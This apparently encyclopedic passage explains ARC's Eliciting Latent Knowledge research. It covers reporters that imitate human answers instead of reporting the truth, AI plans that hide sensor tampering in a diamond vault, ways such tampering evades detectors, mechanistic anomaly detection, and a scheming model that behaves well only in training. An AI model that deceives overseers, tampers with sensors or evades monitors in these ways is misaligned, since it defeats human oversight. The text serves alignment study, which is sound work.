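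For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different data and penalties and treating a plan as dangerous if even one reports tampering, rather than requiring the reporters to agree. A human simulator normally reports tampering only where a person would suspect it, so a report of tampering that no person would have suspected deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

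### More sensors and new experiments

In a separate post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano gave counterexamples to approaches suggested by John Maxwell and others. These approaches use additional observations or comparisons between action sequences to try to expose tampering.

Developers could install extra sensors that the predictor does not have to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. The question about the diamond would be as clear as before, but the bad reporter would predict the extra readings too and imitate a person who has seen all the readings. It may be able to work out where the sensors are, and predicting a few more readings may take little extra computation.

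A more ambitious version trains a model to predict what any described sensor would show, including sensors that nobody has built. Its training examples all come from real sensors, so its predictions for imaginary ones may be meaningless. If the vault finds and corrupts every sensor it can, it is also unclear what an imaginary sensor would have shown, and the correct prediction might be the corrupted reading. The clear-question restriction could exclude this question, but the builder would then lose the method, and the question about the diamond would remain unanswered.

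Another AI could propose experiments to test for tampering. But the vault may have compromised the equipment needed to run them, and in the worst case no available experiment would reveal the truth. The AI might also propose an experiment that tampers with the sensors, which would produce alarming evidence even in an untouched vault.

Developers might look for states in which a short sequence of actions reveals a problem. Suppose that tampering which takes 10*N* + 100 steps can be exposed in *N* steps. A 200-step attack then takes 10 steps to expose, and a 2,100-step attack takes 200. If tampering with an untouched vault takes only 110 steps, and exposing it takes one more, then 111 steps are enough to reveal a problem there. The untouched vault will therefore look more suspicious than the one that underwent the 2,100-step attack.

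A final approach looks for similarities between hidden and visible tampering. An attack that makes the camera show a normal room might differ only slightly from one that makes it show something impossible. The breaker replies with a system that first installs a device to cut the system's power unless the system's next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. Changing even one of those actions prevents the tampering altogether, so no small change to the attack makes the tampering visible. Such counterexamples are extreme, and these methods might still catch much tampering in practice. But the counterexamples involve plain facts about cameras and diamonds, so the clear-question restriction does not exclude them.

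### ARC's assessment in 2021

Christiano and colleagues first thought that the core of the problem was to find any loss function that favored the direct translator. They grew more optimistic before the contest, and by the end of their report they believed that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator. The remaining counterexamples involved more elaborate reporters, such as those that memorize the predictor or fake consistency.

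They could no longer tell whether ELK contained a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical problems with particular methods. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they thought nobody had yet described a counterexample that cleanly captured it. The three disagreed about the prospects. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem at 25 percent. Their report deals only with narrow elicitation, so his 50 percent estimate already assumes that the questions are clear.

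## Border cases, wrong labels, manipulation and learned optimizers

The counterexamples so far all end in a plainly false answer, so asking only clear questions does little to weaken them. This restriction helps much more with some of the other kinds of difficulty that Christiano and colleagues discuss.

### Questions with no settled answer

A builder does not have to handle border cases, but Christiano and colleagues work through four of them to clarify what they have in mind. In each, a question that the AI must answer correctly lies close to one it can ignore.

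One border case is a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people have replaced all its planks. Suppose an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and a woman asks it whether her chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer "yes", since, in her terms, it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, the AI need not decide whether it is still the same chair. But it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair has been sitting there untouched. That answer would also be wrong if somebody had swapped the whole chair for a lookalike, even by means she could not understand.

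In another example, people blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, while their AI attributes it to viruses. The AI does not have to explain viruses. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the theory is too vague to support unambiguous statements, but they still have a rough idea of what the AI should answer. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is people's only explanation for such outbreaks, the AI should report miasma, since the word refers to whatever really causes them. If a terrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone, the AI should not report miasma, because whether somebody poisoned the guests is a clear question under either theory.

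An AI that builds a strawberry from scratch need not answer "Is that really a strawberry?", because people have never settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. But it must not claim that the fruit came from an ordinary plant. The AI might have built the plant too, so a person may have to keep asking where things came from. An ordinary strawberry's history goes back through seeds and plants to one that grew before the AI did anything strange. If asked where the artificial one came from, the AI could again acceptably answer "by chance".

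In the last example, a man called Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". She expects no explanation beyond chance, so the AI may answer "randomness" even if the machines influenced the neuron that decided the number. Then she asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time she does have an explanation, that Bob knows the answer and is telling her honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and works out the answer itself, it is false that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

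The clear-question restriction therefore removes border cases as counterexamples, but the human simulator still fails on the clear questions next to them. If somebody swapped the chair and nobody could detect it, the simulator answers that nothing has happened to the chair. Answering correctly would not require deep insight into strange worlds. In the discussion under ARC's announcement, Xu described the right answer as roughly what people would say if their sensors were working as intended.

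### Labels that are wrong

Clear questions also make it easier to label training data correctly. This matters because any systematic mistake in the labels favors the human simulator.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, focuses on this problem. He imagines one person placing objects on a pedestal while another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI is supposed to learn what a strawberry is from the button presses. Then the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries explains that label, so the most accurate model of the labels has to account for banana peels on the control-room floor. If a plastic strawberry fools her, the model also has to include what makes her believe something is a strawberry.

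A chain of causes runs from the strawberry through the labeler's perception and judgment to the button. Yudkowsky argues that a model of the button press implicitly covers the whole chain, including the later steps that a model of the strawberry leaves out. A sufficiently capable AI therefore predicts the labels best by modeling the labeler, and the problem may appear only once the AI has learned enough psychology. Forbidding it to model her might not help, because it could learn a description of the object so elaborate that it amounts to a model of her reactions. Yudkowsky still thought that machine learning researchers might solve this, for example with a regularizer that keeps all inferences about the labeler in one part of the model, or by stopping the strawberry concept from growing more complex once the AI has learned it well enough.

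Christiano and colleagues regard this as the same underlying problem but would start with the training procedure. Since the baseline strategy can fail even with perfect labels, they argue, developers have to change the procedure anyway, and until they do, they may not know what data it will need. If the new procedure favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with some small number of wrong labels. How many it could tolerate determines how much label quality matters.

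Suppose a regularizer gives the direct translator an advantage *B*, and each wrong label adds *k* to its loss but nothing to the human simulator's. With *n* examples and an error rate *p*, training favors the direct translator as long as

*n* × *p* × *k* < *B*.

If, for illustration, *B* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, the direct translator keeps its advantage as long as there are fewer than 100 mistakes. That allows an error rate of just under 1 percent in 10,000 examples, but less than 1 in 10 million in a billion examples. Christiano warned in an earlier post, *A problem and three ideas*, that even a small advantage from the labels dominates in a large enough dataset.

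Christiano and colleagues aim for a dataset with no mistakes. They calculate that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, developers can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. If errors are independent, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 37 percent chance that the whole dataset has no mistakes, while 1 in 100,000 gives about 90 percent. Sharing parameters with the predictor might let a reporter learn from fewer examples, but it could also favor the human simulator. The hardest cases may also need the most data, because the direct translator is complex there.

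### Penalizing only clear mistakes

One way to reduce errors is to penalize an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong. For each answer *A*, the procedure generates an alternative *A*′. The loss for *A* is 1 if people judge it unambiguously worse than *A*′, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person would say "The diamond is gone" and the reporter outputs "Someone has taken the diamond." If training rewarded exact imitation, the reporter would incur a loss for its wording unless it predicted how the person phrases things, which requires a good model of the person. Under the more forgiving rule, the loss is 0 because neither sentence is clearly worse. "The diamond is on its pedestal" would still get a loss of 1.

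Christiano had suggested this rule in a comment under another earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, but added that he was not sure the problem could be solved. By the time of the report, he and his colleagues saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors. One complication is that probabilities are rarely clearly wrong. If a reporter gives a 10 percent chance that the diamond will stay in the room, and it does stay, people may not be able to say the answer was bad. To avoid this, the predictor can generate one specific version of the scene, so that the reporter can answer "yes" or "no" about it.

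Some wrong labels also do no harm. *A problem and three ideas* gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view, as does a more careful reviewer. If the model has no information about the hidden chair, the label does not favor the human simulator, because the direct translator could not have reported the chair either. The labels only have to be free of mistakes that the model can identify. Developers could look for those with an AI critic that points out how a label might be wrong, and people could leave the scene unlabeled if they were no longer sure.

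A very capable critic might be able to make people doubt anything, so Christiano and colleagues assume that developers would train it with a method such as debate. They also suggest looking for labels with an unusually large effect on training. If a few examples determine whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator, developers may be able to find those examples and recheck or discard them.

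These methods work best with clear questions, because people can be confident about enough of the answers. But people can be confident and wrong, as when a plastic strawberry fools the labeler, so the restriction reduces labeling errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Eliminating the errors would not make the reporter honest either. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an idealized person who makes no mistakes in reasoning. She receives observations ω and answers a question *q* according to

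HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω)),

where *s* is a possible state of the world and *O*(*s*) is what she would observe in it. A well-hidden theft would still fool her, and therefore also a reporter that imitates her. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even when that feedback is perfect.

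### Manipulation that nobody would notice

Some harms can occur without a false answer to any clear question. A person looking at herself 24 hours from now can tell whether she has eaten and whether anyone has shot her. She may not be able to tell whether somebody has talked her into a position she would not really endorse, or infected her with a virus that gradually changes her values. If the machines in Bob's brain steered his apparently random choices toward someone else's goal, "randomness" would still be an acceptable explanation. Narrow elicitation does not distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues think their approaches probably could not solve a more ambitious version that drew this distinction.

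They leave this problem to a separate scheme for deciding which future people to trust. The vault's owner considers the people she might be tomorrow under different plans, questions the AI to check that they are as they appear, and picks the one she would most like to decide on her behalf. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time, so the owner does not have to judge the distant future herself. The AI predicts all these choices and takes the action that the last person in the sequence would favor.

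The scheme handles manipulation by assuming that it is rare unless someone causes it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement, and five years after watching it, the owner decides to devote her time to making paperclips. She can find nothing wrong with how she reached this decision, but beforehand she would have had no strong preference between this advertisement and many others. If there are 1,000 such advertisements, and 999 of the 1,000 people she could become think a world full of paperclips would be bad, the AI can discount the remaining one without anyone understanding how the advertisement worked.

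This has considerable drawbacks. The AI has to answer questions about what other people and AIs could have done but did not do, which Christiano and colleagues think may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. To protect its owner, the AI must also be able to reason about manipulation roughly as well as the manipulator. The majority can also be wrong. Suppose people stay sane in the ordinary atmosphere, but most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them crazy without any obvious symptoms. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would conclude that going crazy was the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI favor conditions close to those humans are adapted to over the average, but it would then have to judge which conditions those are.

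Mistakes could also accumulate. If each person had a 1 percent chance of choosing a bad successor, a sequence of 100 choices would avoid a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable, because people's everyday choices already shape who will make their decisions later. Their scheme also needs an honest reporter from the start. If the owner asked a human simulator whether one of her possible future selves was really her, it would answer "yes" for any impostor who was convincing enough.

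### Predictors that train models of their own

Restricting the questions does not address learned optimizers, which are trained models that themselves run a search or a training process. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that works out what kinds of objects a scene contains, then trains a small model to simulate their interactions more quickly. This inner model may have its own latent knowledge.

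Suppose a thief brings an unfamiliar machine into the vault, and the predictor trains an inner model of how its parts move. Only the inner model represents the moment when the machine lifts the diamond out of the room. To report the theft, the reporter has to extract this fact, so it needs to train an inner reporter. It could do so in either of two ways:

- It could apply the developers' own solution to ELK and obtain an inner direct translator.
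- It could train the inner reporter to give the answers a person would give and obtain an inner human simulator.

Both fit the training labels equally well. The developers would have worked hard to find a solution for the outer reporter because they wanted honest answers, but the training loss doesn't reward the outer reporter for using that solution on the inner model. The outer reporter could translate everything in the predictor's main net correctly and still answer that the diamond is in the room, even though the question is as clear as it was before.

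Solving ELK again for every scene might not add much computation, because the predictor in this example already trains a model for each scene. If a solution adds little computation to ordinary training, it should also add little here.

In a related example, the predictor has something like a pen and paper, and uses an inner model to choose which calculations to do with them. Latent knowledge can then arise in the inner model and in the calculations, so developers have to solve ELK for both.

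Christiano and colleagues have only preliminary ideas for dealing with such predictors. Developers could use imitative generalization to try to identify the inner model and show it to people, who would then apply ELK to it directly. They could also ask the reporter for evidence that its answer is good, for example that the answer comes from the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well. Or they could do nothing and hope that a good solution carries over to the inner model. Christiano and colleagues are skeptical that this would work for a predictor that plans its own calculations, because a powerful enough one may detect that a scene could not have appeared in training and may then behave quite differently.

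"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether learned optimizers would be straightforward to handle once ontology identification was solved, or would contain most of the difficulty. It postpones the question because it is hard to decide what the inner training should do before knowing how to train the outer reporter. According to the report, if a powerful AI arrived with little warning, existing methods might plausibly work in straightforward cases but would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that contain learned optimizers.

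### Reusing the predictor's model of people

The clear-question restriction also doesn't stop the reporter from using the predictor's existing model of human behavior. *A problem and three ideas* illustrates the advantage of this with invented figures. In its example, the predictor's model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe and already includes people. A reporter needs another 1,000 bits to output what those people would say, but 10,000 to translate the predictor's knowledge into language, so a complexity penalty favors imitation by 9,000 bits.

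Christiano proposed to cancel this advantage by training both kinds of reporter together and requiring them to agree on the training questions. With *N* for the trillion bits, the accounting goes as follows:

- Half of the world model and both reporters take *N*/2 + 11,000 bits.
- The other half would normally take *N*/2 bits. But if only about one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people uses language in a way that makes the reporters agree, the requirement saves 10,000 bits.
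- The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for imitation alone.

At best, this would put the two approaches on an equal footing, so Christiano needed a further step to favor honest answers. Evan Hubinger worked with him on a follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

Even if such patches worked, a reporter could still build its own model of people. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that developers could benefit from the predictor's model of people. They expected that any method exploiting it would at best return developers to the case where the predictor has no such model.

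## Asking only whether something happened for the usual reason

Every reporter so far had to learn to answer questions, and training could always reward one that answered as a person would. But the vault's owner may not need answers to reject hidden thefts. She only has to know whether the forecast shows a diamond for the normal reason, which is that a diamond is sitting on its pedestal and reflecting light into a working camera. If she could recognize when the picture has that cause, she could reject every forecast where it has another, without describing the screens, fakes and corrupted memory that might produce the same picture.

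Asking only whether something happened for the usual reason is the strongest case for narrowing the problem, because it replaces translation with a comparison. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022, drawing on joint work with Xu. It developed from an idea about the "reasons" for consistency, which ARC had considered its top candidate for a solution in 2021. A year later, ARC was working almost entirely on this method.

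### The procedure in the vault

The method has four steps:

1. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. They identify what the predictor's forecasts of these scenes have in common. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree about it, and it hardly changes from one moment to the next.
3. They look for an explanation, π, of how the predictor's calculations produce this pattern.
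4. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a safe diamond, they check whether π accounts for that forecast too. If it does not, they reject the plan.

For the third step, the explanation has to start from the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the kinds of input it receives. It is not enough to say that the predictor learned from a world in which diamonds stay put. A simple predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object that persists by default. In a predictor that models physics, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

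Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same only because the robber saw what the diamond looked like and built something that reflects light in the same way. If he tampers with the camera instead, the light from the pedestal no longer determines the picture. Even a replica identical down to the last atom would fail the check. The atoms of an undisturbed diamond stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here the robber engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that if a robber's action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it may be fair to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

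This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even on an input that seems normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let *f*(*x*) measure some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as whether the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input *x*\*, developers want to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary in the trusted data, and how much comes from new ones.

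### Where the human simulator went

The procedure does not train a reporter on people's answers, so a model gains nothing by imitating their beliefs. It also doesn't need a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so it does not matter whether that dictionary would be longer than a description of human reasoning. An attack through transistor physics that no human understands is no longer a special difficulty, because the attack only has to differ from what normally happens, and people don't have to recognize it.

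People's beliefs still matter, but only when people choose the trusted scenes. If a few of those scenes contain thefts that fooled everyone, the full explanation of why diamonds appear safe includes theft. To deal with this, ARC sets a threshold, ε, somewhat above the share of bad scenes that could have been included by mistake.

In the simplest case, there are *N* separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe, and reason *k* occurs with probability *p*ₖ. Nobody knows which reasons are bad. But a set of reasons *S* could be the complete set of good ones if it leaves out no more than a fraction ε of the total:

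Σ *p*ₖ (over *k* in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*.

For a new plan, the procedure looks for the set of this kind that explains the new forecast least well. If that set does not explain the forecast at all, the procedure flags the plan. When the reasons are separate, this means flagging any plan whose reason accounts for a share of ε or less. The following figures are invented.

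| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted scenes | ε = 0.5% | ε = 0.2% | ε = 0.05% |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.6% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A laser barrier stops the thief | 0.3% | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.1% | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| A defense absent from the trusted scenes | 0% | Flag | Flag | Flag |

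With a threshold of 0.2 percent, the procedure tolerates the mistakes in the data and still catches tampering. Only the share of bad scenes matters, regardless of the dataset's size. This is an advantage over training on labels, where even a low error rate can favor the human simulator if the dataset is large enough.

The threshold can also be too high or too low. At 0.5 percent, the procedure rejects the laser barrier, a good defense, and at 0.05 percent it accepts tampering. ARC gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion but diamonds appear safe for a billion equally common reasons, so the procedure can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could use cleaner data and a lower threshold, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons.

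### What counts as a reason

Real explanations are not lists of separate causes with probabilities attached. For a predictor that models physics, ARC wants a kind of argument that first assumes events are independent, then revises the estimate when it finds a connection between them. Such an argument is weaker than a proof, and ARC does not expect a proof even that a diamond present at one moment will probably be there at the next.

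The Alignment Research Center gives an example from the Game of Life. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its cell is alive. Scientists who don't know the rules of this world notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were independent, this pattern would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. It actually occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they train a model that reproduces the pattern.

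Treating every cell in the model as independent does not explain the excess. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, sometimes appear by chance and meet nothing on the way from A to B. This raises the estimate to about 0.004 percent, which is 40 times the estimate from independence but still too low. The argument also suggests a simple test. When the sensors fire 100 steps apart, the scientists check whether a glider appeared and had a clear path. If not, the firings had some other cause.

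In this case, a person could read the explanation and see what a glider is. ARC wants a test that a computer can apply even when the explanation is too long for anyone to read, and that requires defining what an explanation is and what counts as a part of one. If developers can divide an explanation however they like, the method flags every new scene, because every scene has some rare feature. For example, if the new scene has a moth on the camera, as did one of 100,000 trusted scenes, someone could split the explanation into "there is no moth and the diamond stays put" and "there is a moth and the diamond stays put". The first part covers 99.999 percent of the trusted scenes but does not apply to the new one, so the method would reject the plan because of the moth.

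Looking for the simplest explanation might prevent this, because a simple explanation would not include moths. In 2021 ARC hoped that simplicity would be enough, but it came to doubt that it always is. It now hopes to rule out the trick using the structure of the argument. The reasoning that a diamond stays put does not depend on there being no moth, so it should still count as applying when there is one. It is unknown whether anyone can make this precise for a large neural network.

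### Unusual but harmless causes

A better definition of a reason would not prevent all false alarms. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted scenes. Then the usual reason it appears safe is that nobody has touched it. If a robber later comes and the vault stops him with a clever defense, the diamond appears safe for a new reason, and the procedure may flag the defense just as it would flag a hacked camera.

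In the discussion under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the commenter Vaniver argued that in important cases, people typically want to do things for unusual reasons. The vault is a good example, since its owner wants an AI because she can't think of the best defenses herself. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about the method, also counts how mechanistic anomalies relate to bad behavior among the method's core problems.

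A variation on the earlier invented example shows the drawback. It leaves out the borderline plans, keeping the 30 in which the diamond visibly stays safe and the 60 that hide a theft. It also adds 20 plans that protect the diamond through new defenses the owner can't follow. We assume that the detectors below catch every theft.

| Method | Plans accepted | Hidden thefts accepted | New defenses accepted |
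|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human simulator | 110 | 60 | 20 |
| Detector that flags every new defense | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector that recognizes new defenses as safe | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Direct translator | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The detector that flags every new defense keeps the diamond safe, but it accepts only the 30 plans that the owner could have checked herself. In this example, she is no better off with it than with the checkable-case restriction.

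Restricting an AI to plans that work for the usual reasons would limit it less if some plans humans can't understand still worked through familiar mechanisms. For example, the vault might use a very complicated scheme to keep thieves from setting out. The diamond would sit undisturbed in front of a working camera, as it always has, and the detector might accept the plan. ARC argues that an AI restricted in this way could still do things no human can, although how much it could do depends on how its reasoning is organized.

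ARC also suggests using a second sensor to accept new defenses. Suppose the diamond is in view of the camera and also rests on a pressure plate. In the trusted scenes, the two sensors agree because both depend on the diamond. With a clever new defense, they still agree because of the diamond, whereas a robber who fools both sensors makes them agree regardless of the diamond. ARC therefore wants to identify "the diamond is safe" as the latest common cause of the two readings.

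To do this, the procedure considers only explanations that cover the sensors' agreement in the trusted scenes and also cover each sensor's normal reading under the new plan. It then asks whether any of these explanations fails to account for the agreement under the new plan:

- **A clever defense.** To explain each reading, the explanation has to include that the defense kept the diamond safe. To explain the trusted scenes, it has to include that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree. Together these account for the agreement under the new plan, so the procedure accepts it.
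- **Tampering.** An explanation can include that the robber fooled the camera and that he fooled the plate, but leave out that his tampering makes their readings agree. It still explains the trusted scenes, where the agreement comes from the diamond. It does not explain the agreement under the new plan, so the procedure flags the plan.

ARC calls this plausible for the simple explanations it knows how to write down, but can't evaluate it further without a general definition. It isn't clear what it means to explain a correlation in a single scene. The idea also limits how far developers can narrow the problem. ARC sees no way to distinguish the diamond's safety from the events that led to it when there is only one sensor, so developers need several related facts about the diamond even if they have only one question about it.

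ARC accepts that, without some such repair, an anomaly detector might be useful but would not solve ELK. In the Game of Life, the scientists would flag a glider from a glider gun (a pattern that keeps producing gliders) merely because its origin was unusual, even though it is a real glider.

Some of the method's strict results are easier to defend. In ARC's strawberry example, the method should accept a berry that a robot picks in a field, given a repair like the one above, but reject a laboratory imitation and an atom-by-atom copy of a real strawberry. Christiano first thought that rejecting the copy was a mistake, but came to think it was exactly right. If he asked an AI to move him across a room, he would not want it to kill him and put a perfect copy on the other side. Strictness also helps with narrow elicitation, because the method can reject borderline cases without anyone having to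 decide whether they count as strawberries, as long as there are enough ordinary ones.

### Causes that nobody can tell apart

The method also assumes that if two different mechanisms can produce the same forecast, some reasonably fast procedure can identify which one did. Tests for prime numbers show how that assumption could fail.

If *n* is prime, then *aⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* on division by *n*, for every whole number *a*. This gives a quick test, due to Fermat, that does not require finding factors. With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, so 15 is not prime. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every *a*, because 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1 all happen to divide 560. Numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, are rare, so someone who tests numbers at random will almost never meet one.

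A search can make rare exceptions common. Suppose a computer looks for numbers above 100 that are divisible by 3 and pass the Fermat test for every *a*. No prime above 100 is divisible by 3, so every number it finds will be a Carmichael number. Similarly, the vault's search for reassuring forecasts may turn up mostly faked footage, even if faked footage was rare in the trusted scenes.

One test that can tell these numbers from primes looks at square roots of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² = 4,489 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. But Fermat's test doesn't lead automatically to this better one, and mathematicians didn't find fast tests that reliably catch Carmichael numbers until the 1970s. Similarly, training might produce a predictor that forecasts tampered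 footage correctly without producing any calculation that separates tampering from safety, or without making such a calculation easy to find.

The primality example shows that a mechanism can affect a result without leaving an obvious trace in the calculation, but it is not a counterexample to the assumption, because a good test exists. It is unclear whether such a predictor would "know" about the theft in ARC's sense. If it did not, the breaker's story would fail one of ARC's three conditions for a counterexample. Narrow elicitation would not cover the case, and the owner would still lose the diamond.

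This difficulty would not be a reason to go back to training reporters. The Alignment Research Center observes that where its ideas for finding explanations fail, gradient descent probably could not learn the direct translator even from correct labels. If so, no regularizer would help in those cases either.

### ARC's work since 2022

At the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its research about equally between defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them. It thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. But it also argued that finding them was a relatively unambitious goal for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, so failure would be bad news for the whole field.

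An advantage of the narrower task was that researchers could already experiment with it. Christiano thought the models of 2022 provided hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may get a fact wrong because the model lacks that knowledge, or because it predicts that the character would. After learning from many stories with the first kind of error, a good method should be able to flag a story with the second kind.

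The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to theory, and then to a different application. An index of posts about ARC lists work from autumn 2024 on estimating the risk of rare failures in neural networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent ARC overview in which one researcher speaks for himself, describes a plan based on such estimates. ARC would use a model's weights to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically, without waiting to observe a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. So far, for one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs, at least when results are averaged over random weights.

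Mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of this plan and is "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The overview's author can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He still thinks that, if it worked, it could distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one in which somebody has hacked the cameras.

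The overview also addresses a problem from ARC's prize contest, where obfuscated code could conceal a human simulator. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. If a finished model were scrambled this way, looking for the reasons for its behavior would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to watch the model during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. However, the author admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and he would consider continued failure to find one a serious warning sign.

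The Alignment Research Center (ARC) directs readers to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* concerns a model that behaves well in training only so that it can misbehave later. An explanation has to cover this scheming, even though it makes no difference to the model's performance in training, and still leave out countless other details that make no difference either. The objector sees no way to do this. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

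Christiano has also returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a neural network's behavior is not much harder than training the network to produce it, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models according to why the observations look good, but ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects finding any explanations at all to be the bottleneck. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

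## Formal results on when the human simulator can be learned

If ARC's search for explanations fails, developers may have to keep training models by scoring their answers. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about when such training must or might produce a human simulator. Unlike many of ARC's counterexamples, the theorems don't require an enormous predictor or a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Their conditions are also explicit, so readers can check what each restriction changes.

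### The vault as an influence diagram

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with three kinds of variables, to describe training. Chance variables represent facts about the environment, a decision variable the agent's choice, and a utility variable its score. Arrows into the decision come from the variables the agent observes before choosing. In ELK, the choice is an answer *D* to a question about some chance variable *Y*.

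A distribution is one way the environment might behave, for example with many thieves or few. An agent has a policy, or rule for choosing answers, for each distribution. The agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one earns the highest possible expected score there.

Developers can observe some variables but not others. Their training strategy consists of a score that depends only on what they observe, a way to collect data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. They solve ELK if the trained agent is capable and answers honestly even about variables they can't observe.

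An answer is honest if the agent's own model gives no other answer a higher probability:

*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *D* | *o*) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) for every *y*,

where *o* is what the agent observes and *P*ᴬ is probability according to its model. Honest answers can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time. If he follows them on an occasion when they are wrong, he is honest but mistaken. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, and overrules a correct call. He is honest too, although he had all the information he needed.

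For an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answer is also the true one. Suppose the agent's observations establish that the diamond is gone, so the true probability of "gone" is 1. If the agent's estimate is off by 0.3, it gives "gone" a probability of 0.7, and its best guess is still correct. The best guess can be wrong only if the error reaches 0.5. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent that scores well across many distributions must have a nearly accurate model of its environment, which limits this error. Above some level of capability, the best guess is therefore always correct. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the distribution and the agent's answer affects its score only directly.

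Developers can't see what an agent believes, but they can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers wherever they know the truth. Encouraging honesty is harder where they don't know it.

### An evaluator who sees only the footage

Friedl and colleagues add a variable *E* for an evaluator, which makes its best guess about *Y* from what it observes. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches this guess and 0 otherwise. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess.

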